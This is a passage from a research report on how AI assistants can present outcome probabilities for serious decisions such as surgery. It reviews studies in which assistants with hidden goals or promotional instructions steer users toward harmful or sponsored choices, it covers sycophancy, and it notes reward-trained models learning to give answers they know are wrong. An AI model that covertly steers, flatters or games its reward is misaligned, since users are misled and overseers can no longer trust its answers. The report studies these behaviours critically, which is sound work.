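*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to personal decisions. The study gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about money or emotional conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One group talked to a neutral assistant, another to an assistant with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third to an assistant with both that goal and a list of psychological tactics.

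| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Emotional conflicts | 13% | 42% | 42% |

(For money, the paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral assistant and 62% for the hidden goal.)

The psychological tactics made almost no difference, so a company could steer its users without expertise in psychology. Between 76% and 87% of people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. The choices were hypothetical, which probably made people easier to sway.

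In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report an experiment with small but real stakes. They let 2,012 people pick an e-book to keep, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people using a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one, compared with 61% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Warning people and labelling the books "Sponsored" lowered the chatbot's rate to 56%, which was not a significant change. A chatbot instructed both to promote the books and to hide its intent persuaded fewer people (41%), but only 15% of its users reported any bias.

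Akbulut and colleagues tested a choice more like the woman's, between a supplement that works well but has a higher risk of side effects and a milder, safer one. People either talked to a model or read cards that favoured one side. A model instructed to use manipulative tactics reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. A model given only a goal did not, and it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. In financial choices, though, both versions reversed more preferences than the cards, so results from one kind of decision may not carry over to another.

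*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the most reassuring evidence. For eight weeks, people used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation (0.36). But the subject never came up for 40% of them, so they never saw the arguments. A patient who asks an assistant about her operation raises the subject herself, so she would be exposed to any steering.

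Teaching people how language models work may help more than labels do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people played the part of a model in training before an AI tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no reason or book a featured hotel. Their odds of agreeing were 42% lower than those of people who had watched a video on the history of AI (95% interval 4% to 65% lower). The share who agreed to donate to charity was also lower, so the lesson may have made people warier of all persuasion, good or bad.

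### Telling users what they hope for

An assistant can also steer people towards what they already want to believe. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or pleasing them at the expense of accuracy. If the woman writes, "I'm hoping to have the operation and be back in my garden by spring," the assistant can describe her among her roses. If she writes that she dreads hospitals, it can describe a peaceful year at home. Both stories are possible, but either would make her more certain of a preference she hadn't yet tested.

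Scenarios make it easy to steer a user because the assistant only has to pick a different ending. With a full set of counts, it would have to change or omit a number to please her. It could still make her prospects look better by choosing a favorable comparison group, such as by quoting the 8 in 100 figure for people who can climb stairs and ignoring her diabetes.

People seem to like being agreed with, which makes sycophancy hard for them to notice. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people had chosen theories they found partly believable. They rated the AI that argued for the theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and as no more biased. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that flattery was associated with 1.83 times the odds of successful persuasion, even after adjusting for other features of the conversation. Flattery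 wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause. Sabour and colleagues noticed that their manipulative assistant sometimes just reassured people and reinforced what they already thought, especially in emotional conflicts.

The assistant can still describe the garden in spring, as long as it adds that 30 of 100 patients die or need daily help instead.

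## What does respect for a user's own decision require?

Even an assistant that never slants its answers has to decide how much to tell. Suppose the 78-year-old woman asks what recovery from the operation is like. The assistant could add that 15 of 100 patients die within a year, ask whether she wants to hear such figures, or judge whether this figure would help her. People can defend each of these as a way to respect her decision.

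The best argument for giving material probabilities by default is that users can't ask about a risk they have never heard of. A patient who agrees to an operation without being told that it triples her chance of dying within the year hasn't accepted that risk. A fixed disclosure rule is also easy to check, which makes it harder for a company to leave out whatever hurts its sales.

Another view is that the user should choose the format and how much detail to get, because how she makes up her mind is part of her decision. No single format would suit everyone, since most patients want numbers but a sizeable minority prefer words. Surveys can't replace asking the user, because a patient may want numbers about side effects but not about how long she is likely to live.

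The third view is that the assistant should adapt its answer to what it thinks will help, as good doctors routinely do. Someone who has just learned that she may need major surgery is in no state to choose between formats, and she may not know which would help until she has seen it.

### What doctors have to tell patients

In medicine, respect for a patient's decision requires informed consent, which means that the patient agrees to a treatment after learning what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk because she believed that most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean, and that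 this was not in their interest. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was badly injured.

Under the older Bolam test, doctors could largely decide what to disclose, provided that other responsible doctors would have done the same. The judges rejected this for advice about risks. A doctor must now take reasonable care to make the patient aware of reasonable alternatives and of any material risk. A risk is material if either of these is true:

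- A reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it important.
- The doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would probably think it important.

Under the second condition, a figure can be material for one patient and not for another. If the 78-year-old woman says her grandchild is due in three weeks, she needs to know that 10 of 100 patients who have the operation die in the first month, compared with 1 of 100 who decline it.

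The judgment supports disclosing risks by default, but it doesn't require doctors to give a number. The judges held that whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages", since it also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and on the alternatives. They added that a doctor doesn't fulfil her duty by overwhelming a patient with technical information. Still, it is hard for a patient to weigh a risk without some idea of how likely it is.

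The decision also depended on which risk the court considered. The lower courts had looked at the risk of a grave injury to the baby, which was small (about 1 in 500 for nerve damage in the arm, and much less for cerebral palsy or death). The Supreme Court looked at the 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, an emergency that is dangerous for the mother too. An assistant that quoted only the smaller figures would have been accurate but would have omitted the risk Mrs Montgomery most needed to know about.

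The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, asks for more than the court did. Its *Decision making and consent* tells doctors that they should usually mention any risk of serious harm, however unlikely. *The new GMC guidance on consent*, from Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, notes that this goes beyond Montgomery. But the GMC also accepts that nobody can list every possible harm, and tells doctors to tailor the discussion to what matters to the patient. They have to ask what that is, because the guidance warns them against assuming what a patient wants to know. This allows only a weak form of the third view, in which doctors adapt the discussion to what the patient tells them.

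### A frightened user

Suppose the woman writes that she is terrified and hasn't slept. An assistant that always discloses probabilities would open with the death rate, and she might stop reading. An assistant that adapts to her distress might leave the figure out, as several models did when simulated patients sounded anxious.

British law has a narrow "therapeutic exception" that lets doctors withhold information if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. The judges in Montgomery ruled out using it to stop a patient from making a choice that the doctor thinks is wrong, and the GMC specifies that serious harm means more than becoming upset or refusing treatment. By that standard, a patient's fear doesn't justify withholding the figure, though it can justify going slowly. The GMC lets doctors delay some information if they tell the patient that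 there is more to discuss.

For *Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy*, Richter, Giroldi and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 11 experts, 8 Dutch family doctors and 6 people who had, or were likely to have, limited health literacy. The patients said that risk figures can increase fear, but most still preferred counts and icon arrays. They wanted the doctor to go step by step and ask how much detail they wanted.

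The doctors had misjudged some of this. A few doubted that such patients could understand risk information. Doctors also liked to compare medical risks with the risk of a car accident, which confused the patients. Six patients are too few to generalise from, but if experienced doctors guess wrong about what helps, an assistant with only a few typed sentences to go on probably will too.

With the frightened woman, asking works better than either extreme:

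> "Most people get through this operation, but there is a serious risk of dying in the first year. I can tell you now how big that risk is, or we can start with what recovery is like and come back to the risk."

### A user who doesn't want to know

Some people claim a right not to know. The judges in Montgomery largely accepted it, comparing a patient who doesn't want to hear about risks with someone who ignores the leaflet in a medicine packet. A doctor need not discuss the risks with a patient who has made this clear. However, Medical Protection warns that if a patient refuses to hear about the risks, her consent may not be valid, so a surgeon could fulfil the duty to inform and still not be sure of having permission to operate.

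Philosophers disagree in a similar way. Some argue that a woman who refuses to hear an operation's death rate isn't really choosing that operation, only a safer one she imagines. Others reply that she is making a choice about her own peace of mind, and that she can sensibly delegate weighing the figures to her surgeon or her daughter, as people delegate to lawyers and accountants.

The case for respecting a user's refusal to hear the probabilities is convincing only if she knows roughly what she is turning down. If she says "spare me the statistics" because she thinks a risky operation is trivial, she is mistaken about the facts. The assistant can tell her once that there is a serious risk most people would want to consider, and then respect her answer. Insisting on the number after that would override her decision, and so would deciding that deep down she wants to know.

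Respecting her wish also means not hinting at the odds through a hopeful story about her recovery.

### A user who asks "what would you do?"

Research for the UK's General Medical Council (GMC), *Attitudes towards consent and decision making* (2018), found that people want to be very involved in decisions about their care but rely on doctors for clear guidance. The GMC allows doctors to recommend an option as long as they explain why, describe the alternatives and don't press the patient to agree.

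A table of outcomes would not answer the woman's question. "Have the operation" would answer it, but would assume on her behalf how bad it would be to need daily help. The assistant also has no body and won't live with the result, so there is no honest literal answer to what it would do. It can give a conditional one:

> "If depending on carers would make life barely worth living for you, I'd lean towards the operation. If you could live with that and mainly want more time, I'd lean towards declining. Which sounds more like you?"

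### Where the comparison with a doctor fails

An assistant can honour the woman's wish not to know the risks more readily than her surgeon can. Reading the assistant's answer doesn't commit her to anything, and the surgeon will still have to raise the risks with her to get her consent for the operation.

Many decisions outside medicine lack the safeguard of informed consent. Nobody has to obtain it from the man who wants to leave his job and open a bakery, so if the assistant doesn't tell him that he has about a two in three chance of falling short, perhaps nobody will. The case for volunteering probabilities is therefore stronger outside medicine, although the probabilities are often less reliable there.

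A doctor who withholds information from a patient can watch how the patient is coping, raise the subject next week, and answer for the decision to a regulator or a court. An assistant usually can't do any of this, so it has a weaker claim to the therapeutic exception. A popular assistant that plays down risks would also mislead far more people than a surgeon who does the same.

### Helping people work out what matters

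The conditional answer is useful only if the woman knows how she feels about daily help. Values clarification means helping people work out what matters to them in a decision. It can start with an open question, or it can ask for a trade-off:

> "Imagine you could either live with daily help for certain, or take a treatment that would make you independent but might kill you. What is the highest risk of death you would accept?"

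Call her answer *r*. At that risk, the two choices are equally good to her. With independence worth 1 and death worth 0, the value of life with daily help is

*h* = (1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × 0 = 1 − *r*

If she would accept a risk of up to 40 in 100, *h* is 0.6, and the operation scores 0.79 against 0.71 for declining. If she would accept no more than 5 in 100, *h* is 0.95, and declining scores 0.92 against 0.84 for the operation. The GMC recommends a less formal version, in which doctors explore what risks a patient would take to get a result she wants.

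To answer, she needs a description of life with daily help and a sense of what 40 in 100 means. A user who wants only stories, or only numbers, will find the question hard. Her answer also depends on how accurately she imagines living with daily help, and people often predict their own feelings badly.

Failing to ask what a person wants can lead to a serious mistake. *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reports a social worker in Taiwan's account of a person who sat silently through a consultation on end-of-life care and then chose to receive every treatment. The family was shocked and kept asking questions until they learned that the person wanted to die with dignity, so the person had to sign a new decision.

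Hsu and colleagues built a website with three AI assistants for people planning such care. One interviews users about their values, one answers questions, and one reviews the consequences of each choice. Twelve people compared the site with a version that lacked the assistants, and 11 preferred having them. With the assistants, participants also knew more, explored their values further and felt more confident. But the study was tiny, and feeling confident about a choice doesn't mean it fits someone's values.

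Doctors often don't discuss goals and values with seriously ill patients. Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, cite research in which only 37% of seriously ill older adults had had this discussion, on average 33 days before they died. The team tested a voice assistant with 55 emergency department patients, whose average age was 74. It asked five questions, including "What does a good day look like for you?", and was not allowed to discuss diagnosis, prognosis or treatment.

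Forty-nine patients finished the conversation, which took about four and a half minutes on average. They rated how well the assistant heard and understood them at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.49 for their doctors. The difference was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a real one. The assistant made a diagnostic statement in one conversation despite the ban. It also told some tearful patients "I completely understand", a phrase that doctors learn to avoid. The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the patients' care changed afterwards.

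### Do models change their advice when patients state their values?

Asking about values achieves little if the answers don't affect the advice. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models, all since superseded, on two cases based on real medical notes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model saw each case once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 preferences, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller," for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model recommended a treatment and scored how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

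| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average change after a preference | Changed in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 preferences |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |

(The other four preferences, such as wanting to hear all the options, had no expected direction.)

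Every response included a statement that the model had taken the patient's values into account, which is unsurprising because the instructions required it. Basu concludes that the responses acknowledged preferences but the recommendations changed little, by 3% to 7% of the maximum. Those percentages appear to be wrong, because the paper's own formula divides the change by the 4 points between the ends of the scale, which gives 13% to 27%.

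Even those percentages make the models look less responsive than they were. A model that starts at 2 can rise by 3 points but fall by only 1, so with four preferences pointing each way, its average change can't exceed 2 points. If it also didn't move for the four preferences with no expected direction, the limit would be 1.33, which is close to DeepSeek-R1's 1.1. Nobody has shown how far a good doctor would move in these cases, so a small change isn't necessarily a failure.

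It is more worrying that Gemini 3 Pro's recommendations failed to shift in the right direction for three of eight preferences. Simple fixes helped little. When GPT-5.2 had to score each treatment against several criteria before recommending one, its recommendations shifted in the right direction for five preferences instead of four, but this was tested on only one case and could be chance. Making it list the patient's values first slightly reduced the average shift in its recommendations.

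The starting scores matter most for the woman who asks only "what would you do?" Before any patient had stated a preference, GPT-5.2 recommended more aggressive care than Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 3 Pro. This is weak evidence about the models in general, because there were only two cases and the models assigned their own scores. But it suggests that when a user doesn't state her values, the advice she gets may depend on which company's assistant she uses.

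### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec gives some support to each of the three views. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about. This forbids a model from making up a death rate, but doesn't settle whether it should volunteer a real one.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. This counts against hiding a probability from users for their own good. OpenAI also wants its models to consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and to raise these when appropriate, so a model shouldn't just wait for the user to ask. The user still makes the decision, since a model must not treat its prediction of her eventual choice as a choice she has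 already made.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, asked models not to steer users with an agenda of their own. Such a rule covers an assistant that promotes surgery, but it doesn't clearly cover one that leaves out the probabilities whenever a patient sounds afraid, because no agenda is involved.

OpenAI leaves the format largely to the user. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), it removed most of its detailed style rules and wants style to follow users' preferences more closely. This helps a user who knows what she wants, but not one who has never thought about how she wants outcomes presented. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, such as that of the frightened woman who needs a number she may not want.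 OpenAI also admits that its current models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so a model might not follow even a clear rule.

In Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, puts more emphasis on character and virtue and less on rules. That emphasis doesn't determine the format either, because an honest and caring adviser could give the woman the death rate straight away or first ask whether she wants to hear it.

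## How could an assistant be trained to present outcomes well?

To train an assistant to consistently follow a written rule about presenting outcomes, developers have to specify the behaviour, create example conversations that show it, choose a reward that favours it, and check what else the training changed.

For the woman's operation, a first draft of the rule could be:

> "When someone faces a serious choice, give the chance of each main outcome for every option, as counts out of 100 in the same group over the same period. Say where the figures come from, or that you have none. Briefly describe what each outcome is like to live through. Ask what matters to the person before you recommend anything. If the person doesn't want figures, leave them out, but mention once that there is a serious risk."

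Nobody has tested this wording.

The next step is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. If every example describes the same operation, the model may learn a template instead of the rule. Developers can reduce this risk with pairs of conversations that differ in one respect. In one pair, a calm user and a terrified user ask the same question and get the same figures. In another, the operation kills 15 in 100 patients in the first conversation and 45 in 100 in the second, so the counts in the answers change, although the stories could stay the same.

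Ordinary human writing is a poor source of examples for training an assistant to express uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also hedge to be polite to a superior or to avoid blame. It also found that the frequency of hedges depends heavily on the kind of text. A model trained on this writing learns where hedges usually appear, which may have little to do with how uncertain the facts are.

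### Raters who dislike doubt

After fine-tuning, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes those with a high reward more likely. The reward usually comes from people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which one raters will prefer and use its score as the reward.

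If raters dislike hedges, the assistant will learn to drop them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters tended to reject answers that expressed doubt, though they did not favour emphatic wording. A reward model scored plain statements 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The rejected hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways, so the raters' choices alone don't show that the hedging caused the rejections.

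In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence by attaching either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to identical answers. The reward models consistently preferred the high score, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair.

The problem persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model in a public ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced by "I'm not entirely sure". Putting the hedge before the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Training on such scores would encourage an assistant to tell the woman "you should do well" instead of admitting that the death rate is uncertain.

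Both teams found partial fixes. Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to score good answers higher when they came with high confidence, and bad answers higher when they came with low confidence. In one test on school mathematics, this cut the assistant's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Fein and colleagues found and removed the pattern of activity inside reward models that separates hedged from direct answers. The models then scored direct answers higher on questions they got right and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong.

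The same fix reduced bias about length, which matters here because describing each outcome makes an answer longer. An older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, which would train an assistant to leave the descriptions out. The fix did not work for sycophancy, the bias most likely to produce a flattering story.

Raters don't always penalize hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined answers about images that an AI model, GPT-4V, had rated. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. A developer therefore can't assume whether its raters favor or penalize hedges, and correcting for a supposed penalty could worsen the bias if the rater is a model that favors them.

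### A reward for honest confidence

When a question has a known answer, the reward doesn't need to depend on anyone's taste. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

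*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The squared gap is the Brier score, a common proper scoring rule. Suppose the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. It then earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and −*q*² otherwise, so the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term disappears only when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. What remains is *p*², which grows as the answer gets better, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer that is easier to be honest about. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the rewards are:

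| Stated confidence | Expected reward with RLCR | Expected reward for correctness alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A reward for correctness alone is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it gives no reason to admit doubt.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the RLCR reward is exactly twice the average result for a group of users who each act on an answer only if its confidence reaches their own threshold, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. A user with threshold *t* who acts gains 1 − *t* if the answer is right and loses *t* if it is wrong. A model that gives 100% confidence when it is right 70% of the time scores badly because it leads the most cautious users to act when they shouldn't.

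Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They tested it on those questions and six other question sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Before training | Correctness reward | RLCR |
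|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration gap, training task | 53 points | 37 points | 3 points |
| Accuracy, other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration gap, other tasks | 40 points | 46 points | 21 points |

RLCR almost eliminated the gap on the training task with little loss of accuracy. Instructions alone did much less. Telling the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before answering reduced its gap only from 37 to 34 points. But even after RLCR, the gap on unfamiliar tasks was still large, at 21 points, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

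Other teams have had mixed results. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts with a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter model. In the longest attempt, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers did little tuning, so this shows only that the method doesn't work automatically. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that training accuracy and calibration together pulls the model in conflicting directions, and proposes separating them. This is compatible with the calculation above, which shows what behavior earns the highest reward but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

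The reward is safe only if the Brier penalty counts no more than correctness, as Tan, Lin and colleagues show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). If a developer doubles the penalty, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and honestly states 30% confidence gets an average reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with unsafe rewards can learn to do this on some questions in practical datasets.

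### Answer keys don't record what happened to patients

RLCR trains the assistant's confidence in its answers, not the outcome probabilities it gives. A model can learn from an answer key how sure to be that it has stated the published death rate correctly, but not whether that rate is accurate for patients like the woman.

To train a model to estimate outcome probabilities, developers need records of what happened later. The model would read what a surgeon knew about a past patient before the operation and state a probability of death within the year. Training would penalize it by the squared difference between that probability and the result, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival. If 15 of 100 such patients die, always saying 15% gives an average penalty of 0.1275, and always saying 30% gives 0.15. The 15% forecast still receives a penalty because nobody can know in advance which patients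 will die.

That noise makes learning slow. Saying 20% instead of 15% raises the average penalty per patient by only 0.0025, and that difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 800 patients. Each result also takes a year to arrive, though old records can supply many at once.

Surgeons tend to operate on patients who are fit enough, so those who had the operation differ from those who declined, and more records would not remove that difference. A model could predict outcomes in both groups perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen to the woman if she switched from one option to the other. This report proposes training a conversational assistant on such records, but none of the training methods in this section has been tested on patients' later outcomes.

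### Scoring what the reader learns

A good probability is no use to the woman if the answer doesn't get it across. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore scored a text by how well someone could forecast from it. Their method has two stages:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on a topic. Another model merges them into one and turns agreement into confidence, so a claim that appears in 90% of the drafts gets about 90%. The first model then learns to imitate these summaries.
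2. The model writes a new paragraph, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

The log score is also a proper scoring rule, so the reward is highest when the text leads the reader to the true probabilities. To save money, the team trained small models to stand in for the reader, and later tested the results on people.

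The method made Llama 2 7B, an older model, significantly better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy. Results from human and simulated readers matched closely. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to two tasks not included in the training, answering biomedical questions and writing biographies.

This approach suits the choice between scenarios and probabilities because the reward depends on the reader's forecast, whatever format produced it. Suppose the woman reads an answer about the operation and then estimates her chances of death, daily help and independence. If plain counts lead her to 15%, 15% and 70%, the expected score is

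0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.70 ln 0.70 = −0.82

If a hopeful story leads her to forecast 5%, 5% and 90%, her expected score is −0.97, which is worse. If a story convinced her that death was impossible, the penalty for each death would be infinite. Scenarios with counts would score as well as the plain counts if they led to the same forecast.

But if developers asked only about these three outcomes, the assistant would earn no reward for describing them. Developers could add questions that a good description helps people answer, such as how many weeks pass before most patients can dress themselves. The reward would still leave the decision to her, because it would be based on her predictions, not her choice.

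This use of the method is untested. Band and colleagues used quiz questions because they found it hard to trace how what users learn affects the results of real decisions. They also told readers to ignore their own background knowledge, which a patient can't do. Agreement between drafts measures the model's consistency, so 90 of 100 drafts ending with the woman back in her kitchen does not mean that 90 of 100 patients recover.

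### What the newer methods add

Three methods from 2026 deal with related problems, though none of them trains an assistant to explain outcomes to a patient.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and rewrite its answers. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that level using past right and wrong answers, looks up hedges that match the corrected level, and has a language model insert them. This improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used to set up the system. The team used three language models in place of human readers, but checked them against people's ratings of hedging phrases from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025).

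The method could help when an assistant has to express its confidence in words, but it is poorly suited to outcome probabilities. Yeh and colleagues argue for words because people struggle with numerical probabilities, but readers of medicine leaflets made larger errors with words than with numbers.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose et al., 2026) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean producing random answers in the right proportions, such as numbers drawn from a given distribution. The researchers trained 12 models to do this and typically cut the error by a factor of two to four. An assistant with this skill could tell simulated stories in which about 15 of every 100 patients die, but it would have to get the figure of 15 from elsewhere. When the proportions are already known, an ordinary random number generator is exact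 and takes less computation, as the researchers point out. The training also made many of the models worse at arithmetic, which an assistant needs when it compares risks.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, come closest to the woman's problem. They asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, and then asked again after adding the costs of each possible mistake. The costs should affect the decision but not the probability. If unnecessary help costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, it makes sense to help whenever the chance of dropping out is above

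100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%

Before training, when the models answered without showing their reasoning, adding the costs moved their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Fine-tuning on short answers reduced the shift in probabilities to between 2 and 12 points and made the decisions more consistent, including on unfamiliar topics. In the woman's case, an assistant that kept costs out of its probabilities would not change the death rate because she said she dreaded daily help.

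The team also removed some of the values for how bad an outcome would be and trained the models to identify what was missing. Untrained models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases, and trained ones in at least 85%. For the woman, the missing value is how bad she thinks daily help would be, and a model that identified this could ask her instead of recommending an option. However, the training used each model's own probabilities as the target, so a model that wrongly put the death rate at 30 in 100 would learn to keep that estimate.

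### Training from written principles

Parts of the draft rule, such as asking what matters to the user, have no right answer to score against, so developers can use the rule as the standard. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model also compares pairs of answers by those principles, and these comparisons replace some human ratings.

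For the woman's operation, the model might first write "most patients recover well". When prompted to check whether this answer gives the chance of each outcome for both options, the model would find that it leaves out the chance of death and add it. The corrected answer would become a training example.

The principles are not the only influence on the model, which also learns from whatever else the training rewards. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay on confident falsehoods, argues that human ratings still favour complete and confident answers, even though truthfulness is among Constitutional AI's principles. The AI judge can also be biased, as GPT-4V's ratings suggest. A narrow question such as "does the answer say how many people die without the operation?" leaves less room for bias than "which answer is more honest?"

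A developer could combine the methods, using principles to decide what an answer must contain, patient records to train the probabilities, and readers' forecasts to check whether they understood the answer. This combination is also untested.

### How each reward could go wrong

RLCR rewards an accurate confidence score even if it comes at the end of a long answer that a patient has stopped reading. Scoring the forecast a reader makes from the answer is better, but a simulated reader processes every sentence, which a frightened patient may not do. The assistant could learn to write for simulated readers, so developers would need to keep checking the results with people who are free to stop reading.

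A model can also be calibrated while giving every patient the same 15% risk, and the Brier score penalises this only slightly. If the half who can climb stairs have a risk of 8% and the rest 22%, giving everyone 15% produces an average Brier score of 0.1275, compared with about 0.1226 for giving each half its own figure. This difference is so small that the model may never learn to distinguish the two groups during training.

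If a model is rewarded for the user's approval, a story about the woman's garden in spring may earn more reward than an answer that mentions death. One possible safeguard is to give the model the same medical facts twice, once with a user who hopes for surgery and once with a user who dreads it. Training would then reduce the model's reward if readers of the two answers forecast different death rates.

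A scoring rule discourages a model from hedging on everything. Under RLCR, a model that is right 90% of the time earns an average reward of 0.81 if it states 90% confidence and only 0.65 if it states 50%. But suppose the developer adds a second reward from an AI judge that gives hedged answers an extra 0.2. Stating 50% with a hedge now earns 0.85 on average, more than the honest answer, so two rewards that each seem sensible can together teach the model to hedge when it should be confident.

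Training can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before using RLCR on mathematics problems. Its confidence became better calibrated than with RLCR alone, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, a loss that a developer would miss by looking only at calibration.

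## How would one test whether the presentation helps?

An assistant could earn high rewards in training and still leave the 78-year-old woman with a wrong idea of her chances. To find out, developers can grade its answers against a checklist, let it talk to simulated users, or run a trial with people. The first two are cheap enough to repeat for every new version of an assistant, but only a trial shows what people understand and choose. (Whether the figures themselves are right is a separate question, which takes records of what happened to patients.)

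### Grading answers against a checklist

The obvious checklist to borrow comes from the International Patient Decision Aid Standards. *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* describes how 101 people with experience in the field voted on 47 criteria, judging how badly a decision aid could bias a patient if it fell short on each one. After a second vote, 44 remained. Berghold, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension*, applied all of them to five aids for high blood pressure. Many would suit an assistant's answer just as well:

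- It describes what it is like to live with the consequences of each option.
- It shows good and bad features in equal detail.
- It says how uncertain the probabilities are and which group of patients they apply to.
- It gives the probabilities for every option over the same period and out of the same number of people.
- It asks which features matter most to the patient.

A story without counts would fail the standards' criteria on probabilities, but those are optional. Counts alone would fail the criterion on describing consequences, which is one of six that a tool must meet to qualify as a decision aid.

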